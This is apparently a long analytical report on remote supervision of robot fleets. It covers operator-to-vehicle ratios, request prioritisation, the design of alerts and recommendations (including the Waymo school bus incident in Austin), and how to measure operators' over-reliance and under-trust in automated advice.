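Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a triage system to decide which problems to deal with first. The change to the cars is probably the most valuable of these, because it prevents requests when operators have the least time for them, while triage only changes the order in which staff handle problems.

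Company representatives would not say at the hearing when Waymo would have more capacity to respond, or how many operating vehicles it had per remote operator. But two weeks earlier, Waymo had published that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

If 1,500 cars asked for help at once, and all 70 agents worked only on those requests and took an assumed one minute for each, the last cars would wait about 21 minutes. Staffing on the day of the blackout may have been different, but no plausible increase would have made such a queue short.

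The companies keep secret how much help the cars receive in normal operation, but the February figures also set an upper limit on it. With seventy agents on duty at all times, agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. That is less than 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

### What delivery fleets report

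The Korean company Woowa Brothers runs a small fleet of delivery robots around a shop in Seoul. In December 2026 it said that one remote operator could oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level over the same period. If handling times and deliveries per robot stayed the same, that fall alone would raise the number of robots per operator eightfold, from two or three to between 16 and 24.

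Woowa attributes the gains to its updated monitoring system, which gives operators specific tasks when a robot needs help. Previously, operators had to watch every robot continuously, so their attention limited the size of the fleet even when nothing went wrong. But the figure of 20 robots per operator is the company's own estimate, and Woowa doesn't report how long robots wait for help. The whole fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so the estimate is also little evidence of how operators would cope with several hundred robots in a snowstorm.

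Woowa's robots drive 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. At more than 7,000 kilometres of autonomous driving a month, the remaining 0.8 per cent is roughly 56 kilometres. That might be 56 one-kilometre detours around roadworks or 5,600 ten-metre road crossings, and the crossings would interrupt the operator a hundred times as often. A robot that is stuck for ten minutes while an operator works out what is wrong adds nothing to the distance. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the remaining cases are or how many people they need. The number of requests per hour and the distribution of handling times would be far more useful.

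The American company Serve Robotics has replaced hand-coded navigation rules on some of its pavement robots with a learned controller. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Serve announced in December 2026 that the early rollout had cut interventions by supervisors by a third and, in difficult, crowded places, had raised speeds by more than 50 per cent. The effect on staffing depends on whether Serve counts interventions per hour or per kilometre. If the robots need a third fewer interventions per hour, each operator can handle 50 per cent more robots. But if the fall is per kilometre and the robots cover 50 per cent more ground in an hour, the number of interventions per hour stays the same, and the company needs as many operators as before.

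A ratio of robots to remote operators can also leave out people on the ground. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two test districts of Seoul. Workers in ordinary clothes followed the robots with smartphones and controllers, adjusted their routes and fixed faults. In the morning, they drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. Restaurant staff loaded the robots, split orders that did not fit and answered repeated alerts from a separate app. Woowa's service may work differently from what Cheon and Shin saw in these test districts, but anyone comparing fleets should still count this work.

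The same applies to the co-worker in the warehouse cell. If one request in five needs three minutes of the co-worker's time, these requests take up 29 minutes of every hour, and the co-worker still has to refill the bins.

### Deciding which request comes first

Taking requests in order of arrival is simple but can be wasteful. Suppose three requests are waiting when an operator becomes free. The first, from arm 8, will take three minutes, and the second, from arm 2, will take half a minute. The last, from arm 6, will take one minute, but arm 6's box has jammed a conveyor belt and stopped three other arms.

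An old scheduling rule divides the loss from each minute of waiting by the time needed to solve the problem, and the problem with the highest result is handled first. Here the loss is the number of arms stopped, which is 4 for arm 6 and 1 for each of the others. The results are 4 for arm 6, 2 for arm 2 and 0.33 for arm 8.

| Order | Arm 8 | Arm 2 | Arm 6 and its neighbours | Total lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
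| By arrival (8, 2, 6) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 24.5 arm-minutes |
| By the rule (6, 2, 8) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 arm-minutes |

Under this rule, an arm with a slow but harmless problem might wait all day, so its priority should rise with time. Applying the rule also requires estimates of how much would be lost by waiting and how long the help will take. A monitor's predicted chance of failure is a poor substitute for either estimate, for the same reason it is a poor guide to whether an intervention is worthwhile.

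Software can learn to rank robots from an operator's choices, without estimating costs. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) starts with few enough robots for a person to keep track of them all. The software records which robot the person chooses to control at each moment and trains a small neural network to give each robot a score that explains those choices. With a larger fleet, the software scores every robot and switches the person to the one with the highest score.

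The model assumes that the chance of choosing a robot is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person chooses them with probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. Comparing the robots avoids an error made by a simpler method, which trains a classifier to separate the situations in which the person stepped in from those in which they did not. If two arms need help and the operator takes the more urgent one, that classifier learns that the other arm did not need help.

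Swamy and colleagues tested both methods in a video game in which robots cross three rooms full of hazards. A program played the operator, so the researchers knew its true preferences. After training on choices among four robots, their method picked the program's preferred robot out of twelve 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the classifier and about 8 per cent expected from random choice. In a separate study, twelve people each managed twelve simulated robots and did significantly better when the software chose for them.

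Software that copies an operator's choices also copies the operator's mistakes. Since novices in the CSIRO tunnel study often stepped in too early, a company should train such a system on the choices of experienced operators. The method scores each robot independently, so a robotaxi would get no extra priority for having ten others stuck behind it. It can also switch an operator to a different robot at any moment. In a workplace, it would make more sense to switch only between requests, except in an emergency.

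Fleet-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides several operators among a fleet of robots. It ranks the robots by priority, using a rule that designers choose, and assigns the available operators to those at the top. The rule can consider, for example, whether a robot has violated a constraint, how unfamiliar its situation is and how likely it is to fail. The operators' corrections help retrain the shared controller. The researchers judge a ranking rule by how much the fleet achieves for each unit of human effort.

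The 2026 alert rule that Jiang, Paris and colleagues tested on the robot Spot offers a more direct way to score requests. It predicts the robot's progress with help and alone, and the difference is the benefit of helping. Swamy and colleagues used nearly the same quantity as the true preference of their simulated operator. Jiang and colleagues tested their rule with one robot at a time, but the warehouse cell could calculate the difference for each waiting arm and divide it by the expected handling time. A fixed rule should still put anything that endangers people at the top of the queue.

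### Where operators look

Some operators still have to watch several robots at once, for example when a new controller goes into service and nobody trusts its monitor yet. Suppose each of the cell's two operators watches six arms and looks at each camera view for five seconds in turn. If a bag takes 1.5 seconds to slip out of a gripper, the operator has about a one in five chance of seeing any of it.

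Operators do not look at screens in such a regular pattern, either. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) lists four influences on where an operator looks: how conspicuous a view is, how likely something is to happen there, how much it matters, and how much effort it takes to look. An arm waving a bag may therefore draw more attention than a stalled arm that needs help.

Attune is a tool for finding out, before a fleet goes into service, what draws a particular operator's attention. The operator watches videos of two robots at work, each from three cameras, while an eye tracker records every shift of gaze. The tool then replays some of these shifts, and the operator explains why they switched from one view to another. A language model suggests explanations for further shifts and writes a summary, which the operator checks. Designers could use the results to change how the robots behave,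 so that a robot doing routine work does not distract the operator from one doing something risky.

In a user study, Zhou and colleagues found that participants shared some gaze patterns, but other patterns varied between people and situations. A single screen layout may therefore not suit every operator. However, participants explained their gaze from memory, and they may not have known why they looked where they did. The tool also covers only two robots so far, and the researchers did not test whether changing a robot's behaviour helps operators catch more failures.

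Sending operators specific requests, as Woowa does, avoids much of this problem because the software directs their attention. But an arm that never raises an alarm may go unseen for a whole shift. Operators could spend part of their idle time checking randomly chosen arms. Two operators who are each busy 60 per cent of the time have 48 idle minutes between them every hour. Half of that is enough for two one-minute checks on each of the twelve arms, or four on each of six arms and none on the rest. Checking all twelve is better for finding failures that raise no alarm, provided that an operator can break off a check as soon as a request arrives.

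## Putting a recommended next action to an operator or manager

The form of a request affects what the operator checks and how quickly they answer. When film stuck to arm 7's gripper and three grasps failed, the software proposed setting the pack aside, but it could have presented the problem in several other ways.

### Five forms of message

| Form | Message about arm 7 | What the operator must know | Speed | Likely error |
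| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare alert | "Arm 7 has stopped." | How to find the cause and which responses are available | Slowest | Missing the cause, or ignoring the alert after many false ones |
| Yes-or-no question | "Is this pack damaged?" | The answer, and what the arm will do with it | Fast | Giving a correct answer that leads to a wrong action |
| One recommended action | "Put this pack aside?" | Whether the action fits the cause | Fast | Approving without checking |
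| Ranked options | "Put the pack aside, try again, or send the co-worker?" | How the options differ | Moderate | Taking the top option, or the best of a bad list |
| Action unless vetoed | "Putting this pack aside in 10 seconds." | Whether the action is wrong, before time runs out | Fastest | Letting a wrong action go ahead |

A bare alert leaves the diagnosis to the operator. This takes time, but the alert doesn't steer them towards a wrong explanation, and they practise the fault-finding skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. A bare alert suits an experienced operator facing a fault the software can't interpret, provided the arm can wait safely.

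The yes-or-no question is risky in a less obvious way, because whoever writes it decides in advance which facts matter. Here the writer left out the state of the gripper. The operator sees that the pack is fine and correctly answers "no", and the arm tries a fourth grasp with the film still on its gripper. A single recommended action has a similar weakness. Setting a pack aside is a sensible response to three failed grasps, so a busy operator may approve it without looking at the gripper.

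A list of options gives the operator a better chance of noticing an alternative, but this helps only if the right option is on the list. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for remote operators to guide an automated vehicle past road works. Participants preferred choosing from a set of proposed paths to setting waypoints or specifying a trajectory. However, the simulator always offered at least one correct path, so the paper recommends keeping waypoints as a second method for when none of the proposed paths is suitable. In the warehouse cell, a "none of these" button could open the full camera view and the controls for giving other advice.

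When an action proceeds unless vetoed, the software treats silence as consent, even if the operator is still reading or is helping another arm. With two operators and twelve arms that each send four requests an hour, the corrected queueing model gives a 27 per cent chance that a request waits more than ten seconds. If a ten-second countdown began when the arm sent its request, more than a quarter of the proposed actions would take effect before anyone had opened the message. The countdown should therefore start when an operator opens the message, and the arm needs a separate rule for messages that nobody opens. Even then, it is best to let an action proceed unless vetoed only if it is easy to undo, such as slowing an arm down.

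### What the message should contain

A message is easier to judge if it separates what the sensors recorded from what the software concluded. For example, the sensors may record that the gripper closed three times without lifting the pack, and the software may conclude that the pack is too slippery. An operator who reads only the conclusion has no reason to look for film.

Any confidence figure in the message has to be labelled with what it refers to. "80 per cent" could be the chance that the pick will fail, that the diagnosis is right, or that the proposed action will work. Designers can also easily show the monitor's detection rate in place of the chance that an alarm is right. Suppose an arm makes 200 picks an hour and fails in 10 of them, and its monitor catches 8 of those failures and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the good picks. That gives 8 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones,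 so an alarm is right only about 46 per cent of the time, although the monitor detects 80 per cent of failures. Experiments on confidence displays have tested whether operators make good use of such figures.

The operator also needs to know what will happen if they accept the proposal and what will happen if they don't. A deadline shows them how long they have to give a useful answer, such as the three minutes before the lorry for arm 5 leaves.

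Designers often neglect the case in which the operator doesn't respond. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) handles it well in a simulated six-drone search for missing people. When a drone's image software detects a person with fairly high confidence, the drone stops and waits for the operator. When confidence is lower, the drone keeps scanning around the spot, and the operator sees an alert with the confidence level and a time limit. If the new images raise the confidence enough, the drone stops and waits; otherwise it drops the detection and moves on. An unanswered low-confidence alert therefore doesn't hold up the search, though the drone may leave a real person behind.

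Several robotaxi companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often pull over if they can't communicate with a remote operator in time. His office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice, which many Waymo cars failed to do during the San Francisco blackout.

For arm 7, a message with all these elements might read:

> Arm 7 closed its gripper on this pack three times without lifting it. The cause is unknown. The proposed action is to put the pack aside for hand packing, which takes the co-worker about a minute. If the fault is in the gripper, the next pick will fail too. The arm is stopped and holding nothing. If nobody answers by 10:42, the request goes to the other operator.

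The sentence about the gripper matters most because it gives the operator a reason to check the one place where the proposal could be wrong.

Operators can also miss a recommendation because of where it appears on the screen. Barr and colleagues first put the drones' alerts and the software's recommendations in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the alerts and often missed important recommendations, so the researchers combined the two in one list, with a different colour for each.

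The operator's job continues after they answer a request. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who confirms a path, watches the vehicle follow it, and intervenes if something goes wrong. In the warehouse cell, the request could stay open until the next pick succeeds.

### The school bus in Austin

A yes-or-no question played a part in the best-documented failure of remote advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

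At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

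The NTSB has not said what the operator could see or why they answered as they did. Senator Markey's office asked whether the operator had a US driving licence, since Waymo requires its operators abroad to hold only a local one. It also asked whether the operator had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The operator was in Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

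All seven companies that replied assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote only that its system "can" reject suggestions. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a barrier in the way, but it has little basis for rejecting the answer to a question that its own software couldn't settle.

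By early December 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that the board's recommendations are not binding. Koopman also reported that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to suspend its cars during school bus hours and that Waymo refused.

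The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating a wider pattern since October 2025. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix software that could let them pass a stopped school bus after slowing down or stopping. Waymo said it had installed the fix on every affected car by mid-November, about two months before the incident on 12 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after the fix. A query is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as the blog Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

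At the end of November, Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. One reason was that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As in Austin, the cars had correctly stopped but set off again too soon.

### Two other ways to word the question

The rewritten prompts below are an analysis of what different wording might have changed. They do not come from Waymo or the investigators.

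The original prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the operator couldn't see any signals. The prompt also didn't mention that the car would drive on after a "No". A list of options could fix both problems:

> What is the vehicle ahead?
> - A school bus with red lights flashing or a stop arm out. The car will wait.
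> - A school bus with its lights off and its stop arms folded. The car will pass slowly.
> - Not a school bus. The car will drive on.
> - I can't tell. The car will wait and ask another operator.

With the list, an operator who had recognised the bus but overlooked the signals would have had to state that the lights were off and the arms folded, which might have prompted a second look. An operator with a poor picture could have reported that the picture was poor. But the list wouldn't have helped if the operator had misidentified the bus or pressed the wrong button, and it takes longer to read.

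The prompt could instead have recommended the safer action and made it the default:

> Recommended: stay stopped. This may be a school bus picking up children. The car will wait until the bus leaves, unless two operators confirm that its lights are off and its stop arms are folded.

With this wording, a single wrong answer could not have released the car, and without an answer it would have stayed where it was. If each operator wrongly approved a release once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve the same release once in 10,000 cases. In practice their errors would often coincide, because they would be looking at the same video.

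This rule causes more needless waiting and more work for the operators. That seems justified for a possible school bus, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" wastes some time. It would be a bad rule for every dark traffic light in a blackout.

### Nurses who received good and bad advice

A recommendation is safer if the person who receives it can recognise a bad one. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested how well 24 nurses and doctors could do this. The participants played the part of a resource nurse, who assigns each patient on a labour ward a nurse and a room. This is close to the shift manager's job in the warehouse cell.

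Each participant played four ten-minute games in a realistic simulation. A small humanoid robot gave the advice in two games and a computer gave it in the other two, with the same synthetic voice and the same text on the screen. The participant pressed a button to accept or reject the advice. In half of the games, the advice was good and came from software trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven other resource nurses. In the other half, the software recommended the options it ranked lowest, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Nobody told the participants which kind of advice they were getting.

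| Error | Advice from the robot | Advice from the computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected good advice | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |
| Accepted bad advice | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

Neither difference between robot and computer was statistically significant. Overall, participants made the wrong choice about 11 per cent of the time, and they rejected good advice as often as they accepted bad advice.

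The timing of the errors is more informative. The quality of the advice stayed the same for the first two games, then switched from good to bad or from bad to good. Adding up the published counts gives error rates of 15 per cent in the first game, 8 per cent in the second, 16 per cent in the third, just after the switch, and 7 per cent in the fourth. Some of the early errors probably came from unfamiliarity with the simulation, but that can't explain the rise in the third game. Participants seem to have carried over their old expectations of the advice and needed a few minutes to revise them. Operators may have the same difficulty just after their recommendation software changes, so it makes sense to announce such changes.

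Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people adapted better to the switch when the advice came from a robot, but the evidence is weak. In the third game, the error rate was 13 per cent with the robot and 18 per cent with the computer, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The participants' skill at rejecting bad advice may not carry over to subtler mistakes either. Much of the bad advice was obviously wrong to anyone who knew a labour ward, and it came in long runs. A warehouse system that is right 95% of the time gives its operators far less practice at spotting errors, and its errors are likely to look plausible.

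### Advice for one operator of ten robots

Recommendations can also help an operator choose which problem to deal with next. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017), one operator ran a simulated warehouse with ten mobile robots that brought shelves to packing stations. The operator unloaded items, packed orders, cleared fallen products and freed stuck robots. An advice program proposed one action at a time, in text and in a recorded voice. The operator could ignore the advice or switch it off.

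The program chose an action by predicting how many orders the warehouse would fill per minute afterwards, based on the numbers of idle robots, open orders and obstacles. It learned to make this prediction from 150 hours of simulation without an operator. It also allowed for the average time people took to carry out each action. One version looked one action ahead, and others looked two or three.

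Looking more than one action ahead matters when actions help only in combination. Suppose two boxes jam a conveyor belt in the warehouse cell and stop four arms. Removing either box alone changes nothing, so a program that looks one action ahead recommends helping arm 2 instead. If it looks two actions ahead, it finds that removing both boxes restarts the four arms.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested a program of this kind with ten robots searching for green objects in two simulated settings and a real office building. The table gives the average results.

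| Task | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse, 26 orders | No advice / one action ahead | 22 / 24 orders packed |
| Warehouse, 26 orders | One / two actions ahead | 23.8 / 25 |
| Warehouse, different students and a new series of orders | Two / three actions ahead | 18.4 / 21.2 |
| Search of a simulated office, 40 objects | No advice / advice | 31.2 / 37.7 objects found |
| Search of a simulated factory yard, 40 objects | No advice / advice | 30.1 / 34.1 |
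| Search of a real office, 20 objects | No advice / advice | 7 / 14.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The result from the real office is the most striking, although only 12 people took part. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that operators felt more pressure with real robots, which some were afraid of damaging, and so had more to gain from advice.

In the warehouse, computer science students followed 91.6 per cent of the advice from the program that looked one action ahead, but only 80.6 per cent of the better advice from the one that looked two ahead. The better advice may have seemed odd to students who didn't know the plan behind it. An operator might reasonably refuse to remove a box when doing so appears to achieve nothing. If that is the reason, a short note such as "removing both boxes restarts four arms" could help. However, students of other subjects followed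 more than 98 per cent of the advice from the programs that looked two and three actions ahead, so difficulty in understanding the plan can't fully explain the lower figure. Students of other subjects may have relied on the program more, or their series of orders may have been harder.

These percentages also overstate the program's influence. The researchers counted advice as accepted if the operator performed the recommended action while the advice was on the screen, even if the operator would have taken that action anyway.

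High acceptance doesn't guarantee good results either. To measure how long each action took, the researchers had earlier given 30 students a simple program that recommended tasks in order of arrival. They paid the students for each order and for each recommendation they followed. These students packed fewer than 8 orders on average, compared with 22 for the students who later worked without advice. The later group had practised, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the simple program, but it is still a good reason not to reward operators for agreeing with the software.

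Barr and colleagues extended this approach to their six drones, showing the operator the three best actions instead of one. With advice, operators found 20 per cent more targets and the drones searched 26 per cent more of the area, with no significant change in workload. Part of the benefit may have come from actions that operators tended to neglect. They adjusted the drones' search settings or the difficulty rating of an area nearly seven times per session with advice, compared with about twice without it, and about four of the changes made with advice came directly from a recommendation. But the list took a few seconds to update, and operators handled many alerts before it did. In a picking cell, a recommendation could arrive after someone has already solved the problem.

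### Recommending a strategy to a manager

The shift manager also makes decisions that affect the next few hours. For these, a system might recommend a strategy, meaning a set of goals and limits, such as "finish the lorry orders first and run no arm above 80 per cent speed". The manager usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide, so the message can give more detail about the consequences.

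Suppose arm 11's worn gripper pad causes ten extra drops an hour, replacing it takes 15 minutes, and the shift has six hours left. At 200 picks an hour, stopping now would delay about 50 picks, while waiting until the end of the shift would mean about 60 extra drops. If the screen shows both figures, the manager can judge which is worse, and might notice that a quiet half-hour is coming up when the replacement would delay fewer picks.

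It is less clear how many strategies the system should offer. *Towards the Design of User-Centric Strategy Recommendation Systems for Collaborative Human-AI Tasks* (Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 60 people, using the board game Risk. Participants answered three questions about how they liked to play, and their answers matched them to one of eight strategies. Some then saw only that strategy. Others saw three similar strategies, three that included an opposing one, or all eight.

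Participants rated the single strategy as significantly more usable than three similar ones. It also scored higher than the other two formats, but not significantly. The format had no significant effect on workload. Participants didn't have to play the strategies they saw, so the study doesn't show which format leads to better decisions.

People may also like a recommendation because it agrees with them. Participants who felt that the recommendations matched their own preferences rated the system as more intelligent and more usable. In an early pilot, three people who saw one strategy at a time gave high ratings both to the strategy that matched their answers and to its opposite (6.3 and 5.4 out of 7). Dodeja and colleagues therefore showed later participants both strategies side by side. The pilot was far too small to prove anything, but the change is sensible. For a high-stakes decision,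 the manager could see the recommended strategy beside a clearly different one. Three variations on the same plan would take longer to read and offer little choice.

### Recommendations written by language models

A language model can turn logs and camera images into a readable recommendation and answer follow-up questions about it. Evidence on whether this helps people who supervise robots is still limited.

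*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot that used a language model to guide people through a task with one that followed a script. Overall usability did not differ significantly, but perceived confidence was higher with the language model (5.6 compared with 4.4), even though some participants complained about inappropriate answers and long delays. Newer models would probably give fewer bad answers, but operators may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch if fluent wording raises confidence regardless of accuracy. Adding written analysis to a recommendation may not help, since it did not significantly change accuracy or reliance in the *From Text to Trust* (2025) experiment.

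For industrial tasks, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a conversational assistant based on a language model with an ordinary dashboard. It measured how much people intended to rely on each, not whether they would reject a wrong recommendation at work. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which a person approves a plan beforehand, checks it afterwards, or helps when a robot asks. None of the studies it covers measured how the person's mental load in these arrangements changes as the robot team grows.

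Until better evidence exists, a cautious design would have the language model write only the explanation, while ordinary software fills in the proposed action, the deadline and the default from the robot's records. A badly worded explanation could still mislead the operator, but it couldn't change what the arm does when they press "accept".

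## Measuring over-reliance and under-trust

An operator who accepts nearly every recommendation may be using a good system well or may have stopped checking it, and the log of accepted recommendations looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires working out afterwards which recommendations were right, then counting separately how often the operator rejected right ones and accepted wrong ones.

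### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a proposal without checking it or leaving a silent robot alone. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but their actual reliance also depends on the time and work it saves them and on the risks. For example, an operator with six requests waiting may approve a proposal they have doubts about.

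Questionnaires can miss over-reliance, because what people say and what they do can differ widely. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco and a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running unless other indicators confirmed it.

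Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that calling behaviour "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause, and so lead to the wrong remedy. If an operator approves the proposal to set aside arm 7's pack, they may have trusted the software too much, or the camera view may not have shown the film on the gripper. In both cases the operator followed a wrong recommendation, but more training would help only in the first.

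### What an acceptance rate hides

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An acceptance rate doesn't measure that ability. Suppose the software in the warehouse cell makes 200 recommendations, and 160 are right.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
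| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| All | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The operators follow 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations, or 60 per cent, and reject only 5 per cent of the right ones. Their overall acceptance rate of 88 per cent hides this because it sounds reasonable for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. The same acceptance rate, with 24 rejections in total, could have produced anywhere from 68 per cent correct decisions, if every rejected recommendation had been right, to 92 per cent, if every one had been wrong.

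The team's actual accuracy is (152 + 16)/200, or 84 per cent, assuming that operators who override a wrong recommendation always take the right action instead. The software alone would have scored 80 per cent and the operators alone 70 per cent, though the operators' figure is assumed and would have to be measured in practice. If only half of the 16 overrides had led to the right action, the team would have scored 80 per cent, no better than the software alone.

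The 70 per cent figure can also be used to estimate how much the advice helped and harmed. If the operators were equally good at all the cases, they would have got 28 right alone of the 40 where the advice was wrong, but they got only 16 right with it. On the other 160 cases, they would have got 112 right alone and got 152 right with advice. By this estimate, wrong advice led to 12 fewer correct decisions and right advice led to 40 more. The cases that confuse the software are probably harder for people too, so the number lost to wrong advice may be smaller than 12. Experimenters can measure it directly by asking for each person's own answer before showing the recommendation.

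The same counting works when the system has made no recommendation.

| Situation | Error | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Share that the operator accepts |
| The recommendation is right | Under-trust | Share that the operator rejects |
| The robot is failing and no alarm sounds | Over-reliance | Share of these failures that the operator misses |
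| The robot is doing well and no alarm sounds | Under-trust | Share of these attempts that the operator interrupts |

Over-reliance is harder to measure than under-trust because it can be observed only when a recommendation is wrong, which is rare in a good system. Software that is right 98 per cent of the time would have to make about 2,000 recommendations to produce 40 wrong ones. Even then, if operators accepted 60 per cent of those 40, the true acceptance rate could easily lie anywhere between about 45 and 74 per cent.

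### Two responses to an alarm

An operator using a monitor is expected to act when the alarm sounds and get on with other work while it is silent. Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), suggested that these two responses reflect separate dimensions of trust. Alarm researchers call the first compliance and the second reliance. Because "reliance" usually has a broader meaning, we call the second response "reliance on silence" here.

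Complying with alarms makes sense to the extent that a high share of them are right (positive predictive value), and relying on silence makes sense to the extent that a high share of silences are right (negative predictive value). In the earlier example of an arm that fails in 10 of its 200 picks an hour, only 46 per cent of the alarms were right. The monitor stayed silent on 182.5 picks an hour and only 2 of those failed, so its silence was right 98.9 per cent of the time.

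If the developers raise the threshold, the monitor might give only 1.9 false alarms an hour but catch only 6 of the 10 failures. The share of alarms that are correct would then rise to 76 per cent, while the share of silences that are correct would fall to 97.9 per cent. A sensible operator would take the alarms much more seriously and check silent arms a little more often, since missed failures would have doubled from two to four an hour.

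This is why false alarms should mainly damage compliance. Each one gives the operator a reason to doubt the next alarm, but not to doubt silence. Misses should make the operator trust silence less, without making the alarms that do sound less believable.

People follow this logic only roughly. In Meyer's experiment, students used a warning indicator in a sorting task that resembled controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end.

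Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory with alarms that made many errors of a single kind. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

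| Measure | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Correct alarms that participants agreed with | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences that participants agreed with | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| The alarm's errors that participants agreed with | – | 35% | 5% |

As predicted, participants whose alarm sometimes missed events responded to its alerts as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. But they kept checking the gauge when the alarm was silent, and their tracking was worse.

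The false alarms harmed performance more than the theory predicts. Participants took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Without any alarm, they responded to the same failures in only 0.91 seconds. The false alarms also made tracking worse while the alarm was silent, even though participants had no reason to look at the gauge then because this alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports an earlier eye-tracking experiment with simulated drones in which frequent false alarms likewise drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

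So reliance and compliance are not fully independent, at least for false alarms. The evidence on whether misses also weaken compliance is mixed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, varied both predictive values and found compliance relatively stable, but some other experiments found that misses reduce it slightly.

The experiment's alarm sounded in 80 per cent of normal trials, compared with 5 per cent for the cell's monitor, but the experiment is still relevant because operators experience the share of alarms that are correct. That share was 56 per cent in the experiment (40 of 72) and is 46 per cent in the cell, where failures are much rarer. The cell's operators could therefore become just as slow to believe an alarm, and each false alarm also takes up the robot's time.

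### Missing what a reliable system misses

Participants whose alarm missed most failures still caught 95 per cent of the ones it missed, because they knew they had to check for failures themselves. People have little reason to check when an alarm rarely misses anything, and researchers call the resulting lack of checking complacency.

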